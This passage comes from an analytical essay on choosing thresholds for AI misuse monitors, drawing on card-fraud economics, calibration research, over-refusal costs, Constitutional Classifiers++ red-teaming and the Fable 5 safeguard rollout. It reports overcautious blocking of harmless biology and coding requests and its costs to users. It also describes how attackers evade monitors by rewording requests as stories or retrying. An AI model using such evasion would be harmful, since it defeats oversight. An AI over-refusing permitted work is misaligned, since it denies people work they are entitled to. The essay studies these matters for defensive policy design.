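The researchers didn't derive their weights from costs like these. In an earlier version, they gave misses a weight of 1, which implies a ratio of about 200 at the same illustrative base rate. They raised the weight to 5 because the miss rates were extremely high. With the new weight, the probe they eventually selected had a higher false positive rate on ordinary short prompts (0.7%, up from 0.21%) and missed fewer short attacks (8.6%, down from 16.7%).

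Which version is cheaper depends on how much a missed abusive request costs. The table below applies these error rates to a million requests, 100 of them abusive, with each false positive costing $5.

| Weight on misses | Wrong flags | Misses | Total cost if a miss costs $1,000 | Total cost if a miss costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,100 | 16.7 | $27,000 | $94,000 |
| 5 | 7,000 | 8.6 | $44,000 | $78,000 |

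The second version prevents about eight more misses but produces 4,900 more false positives. If one request in 10,000 is abusive, it is worth using when a miss does at least 600 times as much harm as a false positive. A provider's managers may find it easier to discuss whether they would interrupt 600 honest users to stop one attack than whether a weight should be 1 or 5.

The weight of 2 on look-alikes did not affect the threshold, because the validation data contained no look-alikes. It affected only the test score the researchers used to compare monitors. At the threshold they chose, the selected probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of short look-alikes, almost ten times its rate on ordinary prompts. Whether a weight of 2 undervalues security engineers depends on how much of the legitimate traffic they send. If look-alikes made up about 4% of legitimate requests, weights of 2 on look-alikes and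 50 on ordinary prompts would make a wrong flag on an engineer count the same as one on any other user. If look-alikes made up 20%, it would count only about a sixth as much.

### Scores that aren't probabilities

Elkan's formula needs calibrated scores, and language models used as moderators usually don't produce them. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks and found all six overconfident. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the strongest classifiers built for moderation, gave less reliable probabilities than its own model, LLaDA-Guard.

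*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that LLM-based guard models become badly miscalibrated under adversarial conditions, which matter most for misuse.

The cost rule can do harm when probabilities are poorly calibrated. When Correa Bahnsen and colleagues trained their random forest on data in which half the purchases were fraudulent, it overestimated the chance of fraud in real traffic, and the rule performed very badly. The rule became the cheapest option only after they corrected the probabilities. Their follow-up, *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with Calibrated Probabilities* (2014), found that calibrating scores before applying the rule reduced fraud losses, and the card processor began to adopt the method.

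Overconfidence is often easy to reduce. Hu used temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by a single number fitted on labelled examples, and cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Temperature scaling makes a threshold easier to interpret, but it doesn't make the monitor better at telling abuse from honest work, because the order of the scores stays the same.

About half the items in a benchmark like Hu's are harmful, so a provider also has to adjust for the lower base rate in live traffic. Elkan's formula for this is simplest in terms of odds (the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't). If a score is calibrated on evenly balanced data, the provider multiplies its odds by the odds that a live request is abusive, π / (1 − π). A score of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1. If one live request in 10,000 is abusive, those odds become 9 to 9,999, a probability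 of about 0.09%. A request with that score would therefore fall just below the 0.1% threshold. The correction assumes that live attacks and honest requests resemble those in the benchmark and differ only in their proportions.

A provider can also choose a threshold without calibrated scores, as Google's researchers did, by trying many thresholds on labelled data and keeping the one with the lowest cost. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that this amounts to recalibrating the scores. The method still requires a base rate and enough labelled cases near the threshold. If 10,000 requests each have a 0.1% chance of being abusive, a provider would expect only ten of them to be abusive, so checking a threshold that low takes a lot of labelling.

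### Costs that nobody has measured

The cost assigned to a miss is the least reliable number in the calculation. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, describes how a provider could choose a threshold by declaring costs and benefits. The study instead uses a limit on false alarms, and its experiments don't measure the cost of a wrong block or review.

But any threshold, like Google's weights, implies a ratio between the costs of the two errors, even when nobody states those costs. The most familiar default is to choose the threshold with the highest accuracy, which treats both errors as equally costly. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three major 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. It is a poor default because, if one request in 10,000 is abusive, a monitor that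 never flags anything is 99.99% accurate.

A provider can instead work with a range of cost ratios. If it believes a miss is between 100 and 10,000 times as costly as a false positive, its threshold should lie between about 1% and 0.01%. Anywhere in that range, it should block a request with a 5% chance of being abuse and pass one with a 0.001% chance. The exact ratio affects only the decisions on requests that fall between the two thresholds. Flores and colleagues developed measures that compare classifiers over such a range, so a provider can choose a monitor before settling on an exact ratio.

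The best choice of monitor can change within the range. Hu calculated each model's expected cost at different base rates and cost ratios. Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest cost when the two errors had equal weight. When 5% or less of the content was harmful, OLMo-2-7B's cost was lower because it raised fewer false alarms, even though it missed 54% of harmful items. A provider should also consider having no monitor. On Hu's figures, with equal error costs and 5% harmful content, OLMo's errors cost the equivalent of 0.12 false positives per item, compared with 0.05 for flagging nothing.

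Elkan's formula also assumes that costs add up, so that ten wrong blocks are ten times as harmful as one. This is doubtful if all ten fall on the same person, who may tolerate one interruption but cancel a subscription after the tenth. The costs of misses don't always add up either. An attacker who already has a working exploit gains little from a second copy, while the pieces of a decomposed attack may be harmless until the last one arrives. The provider can address some of this by assigning costs to errors per session or per account instead of per request. But it can't treat cases as independent when they compete for limited resources, such as a reviewer's time.

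### Whose costs count

The BBVA calculation counts the bank's costs. If a customer whose card is refused gives up on a €100 purchase, the bank loses a fee of €1.75, but a shop with a 20% margin loses €20 and the customer doesn't get the goods. Wickramanayake and colleagues found a similar split in how researchers price a missed fraud. Some use the purchase amount, which suits a merchant or payment company. Others use the card's remaining credit, which better reflects the risk to the cardholder and the issuing bank.

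Most of the cost of both errors may fall on people other than the AI provider. A wrong block might cost the provider $1 in expected revenue and the user $4 in lost time. A miss might cost the provider $100 in expected legal and reputational damage and the victim of the attack $4,900. Counting everyone's costs gives the $5 and $5,000 used earlier, with a threshold of 0.1%. Counting only the provider's costs gives $1 and $100, with a threshold of about 1%. In this example, a provider that counted only its own costs would let through too much abuse, but with other numbers it could block too many honest users.

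Letting a company set thresholds in its own interest works tolerably well in card payments, because the bank that approves a fraud often has to pay for it. But the company whose model helped a cyberattacker usually doesn't have to pay the victim, which is a good reason to include the victim's losses in C_FN. For the same reason, it makes sense to include the user's lost time in C_FP.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* notes that a limit on the average false-alarm rate doesn't limit the rate for the worst-affected group. Minimising total cost has the same weakness, even when the total is complete, since the threshold with the lowest total can be one where most of the wrong flags fall on a few virologists.

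### Abusers who adapt

The formula takes the probability that a request is abusive as given, but an attacker can change the request. Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite attacks as stories that concealed their purpose. Their selected probe missed 42% of the rewritten attacks, compared with 8.6% of the originals. An attacker can also keep trying, and if each reworded attempt had an independent 8.6% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is about 59%.

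C_FN should be the harm that blocking prevents, which is less than the full harm of the attack if some blocked attackers still succeed by rewording the request or switching to another model. If only one correct block in five stopped a $5,000 attack, each would prevent $1,000 of harm on average. The threshold would then rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, and the provider would interrupt fewer honest users.

A strict threshold can also deter attackers. If they expect to be caught, some won't try, and the harm this prevents never appears in the provider's logs. But a strict threshold may discourage honest users too. Kaplow (2011), in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, analyses a similar problem in law, where a weaker standard of proof deters more harmful acts but also discourages useful ones. In Kaplow's model, the best standard is very different from rules based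 on the probability that the accused is guilty. By analogy, a threshold that minimises the expected cost of each request could still be wrong if it led biologists to stop asking useful questions.

A provider could compare whole policies, for example by running two thresholds for several weeks and observing how honest users and known abusers behave under each. The results would be hard to interpret, because if flags fell under the stricter threshold, abusers might have left or might have learned to word their requests to evade the monitor.

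## What a wrong block costs: measured customer loss and other burdens

Wedge and colleagues put the cost of wrongly refusing a €100 purchase at 88 cents, which covers only lost fees, not the chance that the cardholder stops using the card. Losing a customer can cost a bank hundreds of euros in future profit, so even a small chance of it may matter far more than the fees. Published estimates of how many affected customers are lost range from a fifth to two-fifths, but they come from very different kinds of evidence.

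### What surveys and card records show

The weakest evidence comes from asking people what they would do, because saying you would leave a bank is easier than moving your account. Aite Group's *Combating False Declines Through Customer Engagement* (2017) draws on a January 2017 survey of 1,095 US consumers. More than 42% said that a false decline would motivate them to leave their bank, according to ATM Marketplace's *Millennials likely to bail on banks, card companies* (2017). Among millennials, 59% said they were very or somewhat likely to leave, compared with 21% of seniors. In ClearSale's *The Lifetime Impact of Ecommerce False Declines, Generation by Generation*, between 40% and 42% of online shoppers surveyed each year from 2021 to 2023 said they would boycott a shop that wrongly declined them.

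Asking people what they did is somewhat better. Javelin's *False-Positive Card Declines Push Consumers to Abandon Issuers and Merchants* (2015) estimates that 15% of cardholders had at least one purchase wrongly declined in the previous year. Of those, 39% reported abandoning the card. The survey covered 3,200 adults, so the 39% comes from fewer than 500 people, which would give a margin of error of at least four percentage points. Memory is probably a bigger problem. Someone who left a bank in anger will remember the decline, while someone who tried the card again a minute later may have forgotten it.

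*False Dichotomy* (Davie, 2020) describes a study by the payments company Fiserv of how 20 million US debit cardholders used their cards. About 20% of those who had more than one false decline within six months stopped using the card. Average monthly spending per card fell by 15% over the six months after the last decline. Davie, a Fiserv executive, suggests that around 20% may also leave after a single false decline, but the study's figure covers only people who had at least two. The two results are slightly odd together, because average spending should have fallen by 20% if a fifth of typical cards fell out of use and spending on the rest didn't change. Perhaps light users were more likely to stop, or the average covers only cards still in use.

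Fiserv's study is the most useful of these because it doesn't rely on self-reports. However, no peer-reviewed study appears to have measured how many customers leave because of a false decline, and none of the industry figures comes from research that could establish cause.

### Why the card figures are hard to trust

Davie gives no comparison group. People stop using debit cards for many reasons, such as moving to another city or getting a better offer from another bank. If 12% of similar cardholders would have stopped in the same period anyway, false declines would explain only 8 of Fiserv's 20 percentage points.

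Similar cardholders are hard to find because wrong declines fall mostly on people who spend a lot. FICO's *To Boost Customer Centricity, Focus on Your High Spenders* reports that the top-spending fifth of accounts accounted for nearly 50% of transactions, 70% of spending and about 75% of the value wrongly declined. Per account, that value was 12 times the average for other customers. Most of the gap reflects their higher spending, since each dollar they spent was only about 1.3 times as likely to be wrongly declined.

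This pattern could bias a simple comparison in either direction. Heavy spenders may be reluctant to abandon a card they use for everything, so comparing them with average cardholders would understate the loss. But banks often decline purchases when someone's spending is unusual, for example on holiday. Spending would have dropped after the holiday even if every purchase had gone through, and a before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute that drop to the declined purchase.

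Most of the companies behind these figures sell fraud prevention, including ClearSale, FICO and Iovation, which worked with Aite on the 2017 survey. Riskified, another fraud-prevention company, says in *How Consumers Respond To False Declines* that it commissioned a white paper from Javelin, based on a survey of 3,200 consumers about declines in 2014. This doesn't make the numbers false, but a company that sells more accurate screening has little reason to publish evidence that declines don't bother customers.

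The total value of false declines is even more misleading. Javelin estimated that banks wrongly declined almost $118 billion of purchases a year, but many of those customers will have tried again or paid another way. The widely repeated comparison with about $9 billion of card fraud therefore doesn't show that false declines cost 13 times as much. On Wedge and colleagues' assumptions, issuers would lose about $1 billion in fees. Shops could lose considerably more, but only where the customer gave up on buying.

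The comparison also leaves out the fraud that declines prevented, since the $9 billion covers only fraud that got through. A bank choosing a threshold needs to know how much more fraud it would suffer if it declined fewer purchases. Financial IT's *False Declines Are Quietly Costing Merchants More Than Fraud Itself, Warns Chargebacks911* (2025) comes closer, claiming that filters can block 75 times more legitimate revenue than the fraud they stop. But that figure includes the full value of every blocked purchase, even when the customer paid another way.

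Estimates of the scale of the problem also differ. Aite's report put US false declines at $264 billion for 2016, more than twice Javelin's earlier figure. But Javelin's follow-up, *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* (Marchini, 2018), found that false declines affected 6.7% of consumers in 2017, less than half the 15% of cardholders reported in the 2015 release.

### Fraud drives customers away too

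A bank can also lose customers by missing fraud. *Banks that identify fraudsters increase loyalty, retain more defrauded customers* (Roddel, 2025) describes a study by Vamsi Kanuri, Sriram Somanchi and Rahul Telang of five years of records on 422,953 customers of a large US bank. Compared with customers who had never suffered fraud, defrauded customers were 40% more likely to leave if the bank could not tell them who was responsible, and 62% less likely to leave if it identified the culprit, perhaps because the bank had shown that it could protect them.

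In an earlier paper, *Security, Fraudulent transactions and Customer Loyalty*, two of the researchers, Somanchi and Telang, found that 6.7% of customers closed all their accounts within six months of an unauthorised transaction, compared with 3.8% of a matched group with similar balances and account histories. These customers left even though the bank had refunded them within ten days.

After adjusting for other differences, the researchers put the effect at 3.2 percentage points. When they instead compared victims who left soon after a fraud with victims who stayed on and might leave later, the estimate fell to about one point. Changing the comparison group therefore removed about two-thirds of the effect, even though this study had much better controls than any published work on false declines.

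The same data include cases a little like a false accusation, in which the bank investigated a customer's fraud claim, decided that the payment was genuine and refused a refund. Of these customers, 13.1% left within six months. The estimated effect was 7.3 percentage points with the first method and 2.7 with the second. The study can't isolate the effect of being disbelieved, because all of these customers were also denied money and some had presumably made the payment themselves.

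### Adding lost customers to the threshold

With only the lost fee of €0.88 set against a €100 fraud, the expected-cost rule gives a threshold of about 0.9%.

Suppose a wrong refusal also creates a 5% chance of losing a customer who would have brought the bank €300 in future profit. The expected loss is €15, which raises C_FP, the cost of a false positive, to €15.88 and the threshold to about 14%. The €300 is invented, and nobody has measured the 5%. The table shows how much the threshold depends on the chance of losing the customer.

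| Chance that a wrong refusal loses the customer | Cost of a wrong refusal | Threshold for a €100 purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | €0.88 | 0.9% |
| 1% | €3.88 | 3.7% |
| 5% | €15.88 | 14% |
| 20% | €60.88 | 38% |
| 39% | €117.88 | 54% |

The last two rows treat Fiserv's and Javelin's figures as if false declines had caused all the departures. Javelin's 39% then implies that the bank should approve a €100 purchase even if it is slightly more likely than not to be fraudulent. No bank would do that, which is another reason to doubt that the 39% measures the effect of a single decline.

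The threshold now also depends on the size of the purchase, because a lost customer costs the bank the same whether it refused payment for a coffee or a laptop. If a wrong block has a 5% chance of losing a customer worth €300, the threshold is about 43% for a €20 purchase and 2.3% for a €1,000 one.

Accounting for customers who leave after a missed fraud lowers the threshold, but only slightly in this example. If a missed fraud adds three percentage points to the chance of losing the same €300 customer, the cost of a miss rises from €100 to €109 and the threshold falls from about 14% to 13%.

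The result depends even more on whose costs an AI provider counts. In the earlier example, the provider bore $1 of the $5 cost of a wrong block and $100 of the $5,000 cost of a miss. If its expected loss from a wrong block were $15 instead of $1, the threshold based on everyone's costs would rise from 0.1% to 0.4%, and the threshold based only on the provider's costs would rise from 1% to 13%.

A bank may lose customers both when it wrongly blocks a payment and when it misses a card fraud, because the fraud victim is also its customer. AI providers mostly lack this safeguard against lax thresholds, since the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack usually has no account with the provider to close. A provider that set its threshold by watching cancellations would therefore loosen its monitor too far, unless it also accounted for harm to outsiders.

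### What AI users do after a refusal

No AI provider appears to have published how many customers it has lost to wrong blocks. When Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026, it acknowledged having known that the original ones would frustrate legitimate users, but it did not say how many had left.

The closest thing to causal evidence comes from Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model will sometimes refuse a prompt and sometimes answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared what users did next in each case, using two public collections of chatbot conversations. Thirteen samples, each covering one model and one set of conversations, had enough data. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance that the user sent another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

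Simply comparing refused and answered users would have greatly overstated the loss for some models. For Koala-13b, an early open model, the gap fell from 21 points to three after Kireyev adjusted for what people had asked, and the remaining gap could have been due to chance. People who make risky requests tend to end the conversation sooner whatever the model replies. Fiserv's 20% may contain a similar error.

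The effect also varied between groups of users. A refusal by the same version of GPT-4o reduced the chance of another message by 7.6 points in general traffic but only 2.9 points in a sample chosen to contain more risky requests. In one sample of GPT-3.5 conversations, refusals seemed to make people more likely to continue, but the estimate was very uncertain. Kireyev found that 78% of these users' non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request, so people who continued weren't necessarily satisfied. Some may have been honest users trying to get their work done, and others may have been looking for a jailbreak.

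Kireyev's results can't be used directly to set C_FP. They measure whether someone continued a conversation, and a person who gives up on one question may return the next day. The refusals came from the models, not from separate monitors, and some of them were correct. The users were mostly enthusiasts and testers on research-related platforms, and they may behave differently from paying customers.

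How a provider refuses probably matters too. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 participants evaluated 3,840 query-response pairs. Responses that gave general information but left out actionable details reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The study measured what people thought of the responses, so it doesn't show whether fewer users would have left.

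Evidence that people switch to other services is mostly anecdotal. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), an interview study of people who had used chatbots for mental health support, some participants stopped using the chatbot after refusals and one moved from ChatGPT to Gemini.

In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, helps remove human cells from clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, all answered. Quick, a molecular biologist, scored the best of their answers at 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. One of the top-scoring answers cost five cents. Constantinides and Quick advise researchers whose field the classifiers flag as risky to keep a backup model.

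This was a single question, graded by the person who wrote it, but it suggests that an AI user can leave far more easily than a bank customer, at least for one task. Users can also leave gradually, by sending more of their work elsewhere while keeping their subscription, and a provider that counts only cancellations would miss this.

A wrong block can also drive away people who were not blocked themselves. In November 2026, Google suspended the account of a developer who was trying to use Antigravity, its coding app. Google said its systems for preventing account hijacking had made a mistake, and that the suspension had nothing to do with AI use. It compared those systems to a bank's checks for fraudulent access. Sharma (2026) reports in *A Google account ban just went viral* that the developer had the account back within a day, but millions of people saw the original post. Many developers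 said they would keep Gemini away from their main accounts, and the programmer Steve Yegge said he would not consider a Google model again for months. These are statements of intent, like the answers to Aite's survey, but if even a few people act on them, the provider will lose customers it never blocked.

### Burdens that don't show up as lost customers

Many people put up with wrong blocks and keep paying, so their losses don't appear in a count of cancellations.

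The most direct loss is work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests tripped the safeguards and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. A block on an opening question may waste a minute, but one near the end of a long agent run can waste the whole run, plus the time someone needs to work out what the agent had finished. If a wrong block wasted 40 minutes of a user's time at $60 an hour, the user's loss would be $40 instead of the $4 assumed in the earlier example. This change alone would raise the threshold from 0.1% to about 0.8%.

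Wrong blocks may interrupt some users constantly. Mike Famulare, who studies the spread of disease at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable 5 blocked inputs such as "Hello", according to the June 2026 article *It blocked us at 'hello'*. The greeting was harmless, so the classifier may have reacted to something else in the session, such as a file or stored memory about diseases.

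Lost research is harder to measure. A blocked biologist still gets an answer from the weaker Opus 5, so the loss is the difference between the two models' answers, which might be trivial for most questions and large for a few. If it delays a treatment, most of the harm falls on patients who have never used the model. Anthropic argues that without the broad classifier, it would have had to delay Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. Biologists would have had no access during that delay either, so launching with the classifier didn't leave them worse off than delaying would have. Their burden comes from how long the restrictions last after other people have the model.

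Losing an account is worse than losing an answer, particularly when the account controls other services. The Google account in Sharma's report was a secondary one, but a main account can hold someone's email, photos and the means of resetting passwords elsewhere. Another developer said a freeze on a Google payments account had stopped their advertising income and suspended their YouTube earnings. Google says breaking Gemini's rules normally leads to a warning and then the loss of that service alone, which limits the damage from a false positive. Losing an account used only for AI can still harm users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* describes unverified reports from November 2026 that closures had left users without their saved chats and memories.

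Wrongly blocked users may also feel accused. Chargebacks911 claims that 80% of cardholders find a false decline embarrassing as well as annoying. A block by an AI monitor can imply something more serious than a stolen card, such as an attempt to build a weapon. For someone seeking mental health support, a refusal may also feel like a rejection. One participant in *Beyond the Single Turn* later came to see the refusal as "just a machine trying to be safe". Where a provider keeps a risk record for each account, one wrong flag may also lead to closer monitoring and stricter blocking later.

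Finally, some people can't leave, because their employer may have chosen the AI system or their research may need the strongest model available. Kireyev notes that companies that build products on a provider's model can't adjust the model's refusals, and their customers may not know which provider is responsible. Somanchi and Telang found that bank customers were less likely to leave in the county where the bank had a larger market share. Whether people leave evidently depends on their alternatives as well as on how badly they feel treated. A provider that measures harm to users by counting cancellations will therefore undercount the harm to people with few alternatives.

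### An experiment that would measure AI attrition

A provider could measure much of this by randomly giving some users a looser threshold. Kireyev explains that such tests are difficult because the provider would have to answer risky requests that it would normally refuse. Anthropic could avoid most of this problem by loosening the threshold only within its safety margin, which consists of requests that it considers very likely benign but blocks anyway. It would still block harmful and dual-use requests for everyone.

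The provider should assign whole accounts to a threshold, or whole organisations where colleagues share projects, rather than individual requests. If the system answered a question on Monday and blocked a similar one on Tuesday, users would find it erratic, and the provider couldn't tell which threshold had made them leave. In both groups, the provider should record each request that the current threshold would block. Each account should enter the comparison at its first request in the margin, because most people will never send one and including them would dilute the result. The only planned difference between the groups would then be whether the provider blocked that request and similar later ones.

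Six months would be long enough to compare the results with the bank studies. The provider could track downgrades, weekly use and spending as well as cancellations. It could also ask a sample of users how much time they had lost and whether they had moved work to another model, which would capture some of the burden on people who stay.

The number of accounts needed depends on the size of the effect. If 20% of users normally cancel within six months, the provider would need about 6,500 affected accounts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point difference at the 5% significance level. A one-point difference would require about 26,000. A large provider could probably find that many among people asking everyday health questions, but it would struggle to find enough virologists, who may suffer most. For small professions, it might have to rely on changes in use and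 on interviews.

Without running an experiment, a provider could measure the harm of wrong blocks by comparing users whose first borderline request scored just above the threshold with users whose first one scored just below it. The requests would be nearly identical on average, but the monitor would have blocked only those above the threshold. The comparison uses first requests because people who have already been blocked may reword later ones until they pass. It measures the harm of wrong blocks near the current threshold, where a small change to the threshold would affect which requests are blocked. Human reviewers would need to remove abusive requests from both groups, since losing an abusive user is not a harm.

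Neither method would count people who stayed away because of a story like the one about Google. An experiment would also carry some risk, because a few of the requests judged "very likely benign" could still be harmful. The provider could limit that risk by leaving out the fields where a single miss could be catastrophic, but it would then learn nothing about the harm wrong blocks do in those fields, where it blocks most aggressively.

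## Safety margins and fixed error limits when a miss could be catastrophic

The expected-cost rule requires a dollar figure for a miss, and nobody has a credible one for an answer that helps someone make a biological weapon. If a false positive costs $5, a provider that prices such a miss at $10 million should block anything with more than a one-in-two-million chance of being abuse, and at $1 billion the threshold falls to one in 200 million. No monitor can measure probabilities that small. A provider can instead cap the rate of one kind of error and minimize the other.

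### Capping one error and minimising the other

Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who worked out in 1933 which test catches the most true cases while keeping its false-alarm rate within a fixed limit. The test uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a piece of evidence is in abusive requests than in legitimate ones. The best possible monitor flags requests in descending order of this ratio until its false-positive rate reaches the limit. A real provider doesn't know the exact ratios, so it ranks requests by the monitor's score and sets the threshold where the error rate on test data reaches the limit.

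A provider can set a fixed limit on either false positives or misses. In the imaginary set of 1,000 requests, the provider tried thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. It would choose a different threshold under each of the two limits below.

| Limit | Threshold chosen | Abuse caught | Legitimate requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5% false positives | 0.5 | 80% | 5% |
| At most 10% misses | 0.3 | 92% | 15% |

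The choice of limit also determines who benefits when the monitor improves. The better monitor described earlier caught 90% of abuse at a threshold of 0.5 and wrongly flagged 2% of legitimate requests. Under the limit on misses, the provider could raise the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5, and the false-positive rate would fall from 15% to 2%. Under the limit on false positives, the provider could lower the threshold to catch more abuse, and legitimate users would notice no difference.

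A limit still implies a price. If L is a request's likelihood ratio and π is the base rate, the odds that the request is abusive are L × π / (1 − π). The expected-cost rule blocks a request when those odds exceed C_FP / C_FN, which means when

L > (1 − π) / π × C_FP / C_FN

Suppose a 0.1% limit on false positives puts the threshold at L = 20, and one request in 10,000 is abusive. The provider is then treating a miss as about 500 times as bad as a false positive (9,999 / 20). If abuse became ten times as common, the expected-cost rule would lower the threshold to about L = 2, but a provider following the fixed limit would leave it at 20. The fixed limit is convenient when the base rate is unknown, but it keeps the provider from lowering the threshold during a wave of attacks.

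### A limit on false positives: Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares classifiers that Anthropic's researchers developed to stop the company's models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers tuned each design to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how well it withstood attack. Because every design had the same refusal rate on WildChat, none could look more robust just by refusing more.

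The final system has two stages. A probe reads the model's activations during every exchange. If the probe's score passes a first threshold, a separate language model also scores the exchange, and the final decision uses a weighted average of the two scores. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic tested the system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, where it scored requests without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%, so about 99% of the escalated requests were not flagged.

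A provider can use two stages to limit both misses and false positives. In an earlier two-stage version, the researchers limited misses by setting the first threshold to catch the vast majority of known attacks. They limited false positives by setting the second stage to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used alone. A first stage that flags too readily does little harm to honest users because a flag only triggers another check.

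To test robustness, Anthropic paid red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to look for one technique that would extract answers to eight dangerous questions. The researchers counted a technique as high-risk if it extracted answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system.

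| System | Share of live traffic refused | Attempts | High-risk techniques found | Rate per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Earlier two-stage version | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final two-stage system | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

No technique answered all eight questions at that level of detail on the final system. The ranking is less certain than it looks because the counts are small. If the final system were no more robust than the previous generation, red-teamers would still have found at most one technique about 15% of the time, assuming attempts are independent. The researchers also changed the questions and payments partway through the programme. The saving in computing is much clearer, since the final system needs about a thirtieth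 as much as the previous generation.

The 0.1% limit set on WildChat did not exactly predict refusal rates on live traffic. The previous generation and the classifier that reads question and answer together had the same limit, but one refused almost twice as much live traffic as the other. Both refused less than 0.1% of live traffic, so users saw fewer refusals than the limit allowed, though this might not hold with a different mix of customers.

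An average limit also does little to protect specialists. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe tuned to the same 0.1% limit flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, even though it stopped attacks about as well as the better classifier. A provider that compared them only on the WildChat limit wouldn't see this difference.

A limit on false positives doesn't guarantee anything about misses. Experts outside the paid programme found techniques that worked across the target questions on the earlier two-stage version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

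### A limit on misses: European payment rules

European Union rules normally require payment companies to check an online payer's identity with two factors, such as a password and a code on a phone. The European Commission's technical standards, Delegated Regulation 2018/389, let a company skip this check for payments that its monitor scores as low-risk, provided that its fraud rate is no higher than a reference rate. The reference rate is lower for larger payments.

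| Payments up to | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The company calculates its fraud rate for each type of online payment over 90 days, dividing the value of fraudulent payments by the value of all payments of that type. If the rate exceeds the reference rate for two quarters in a row, the company has to stop using the exemption until its rate has been back down for a quarter. The EU is replacing the law behind these standards, so the figures may change.

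A company that lets little fraud through can interrupt fewer customers. Shoppers often abandon a purchase when they have to find a code, so the company has a commercial reason to improve its monitor.

The fraud rate divides missed fraud by all payments rather than by all attempted fraud, so it differs from a miss rate. If thieves attempted fraud worth 0.2% of a company's card payments, the company could miss 65% of it and still meet the 0.13% limit. If they attempted ten times as much, it could miss only 6.5%. The limit becomes stricter as attacks become more common, whereas a fixed miss rate would let the total harm grow.

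An AI provider couldn't follow such a rule at present, because it learns of very few of its misses. It can measure how many known attacks its monitor catches, including those that red-teamers submit, but not how many unknown ones get through. A safety margin partly allows for these unknown attacks. The provider sets the threshold to flag more innocent-looking activity than its test results require, in case real abuse looks more innocent than the abuse it has tested.

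### Fable 5 from launch to the August update

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which the company offered only to selected partners because of its skill at hacking. The public release of Fable 5 therefore depended on the safeguards.

In biology, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. It said it was blocking more because well-resourced groups might now seek its models' help with dangerous research, and because the models had become better at practical science. In one test, they outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. This skill is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

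The company therefore sent almost all biology requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even asking "What is protein?" triggered the switch, though Fable was answering the question normally by the time the article appeared. According to the article, the filters are almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model's.

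For cybersecurity, Anthropic made the safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. The company also describes the margin as a buffer against jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier can only get probably harmless requests through, and has to get much further past it to get dangerous ones through.

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The order barred foreign nationals from accessing the models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended them for everyone.

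The company's own tests later found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws. All eight other models it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company said the researchers had reached the safety margin and gone no further. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but wrongly flags more routine coding. It announced the classifier on June 30 and restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

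If Anthropic is right about the other models, blocking this technique prevented very little harm, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Blocking it could still have been a sensible decision for the company, because access to its two newest models had been suspended for more than two weeks and another such report might have had the same result. A miss can therefore hurt a provider through a government's reaction, which may have little to do with how much harm the miss did. In this case, programmers bore part of the burden through extra false positives.

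In July, Anthropic published the four categories that its cyber classifiers are trained to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
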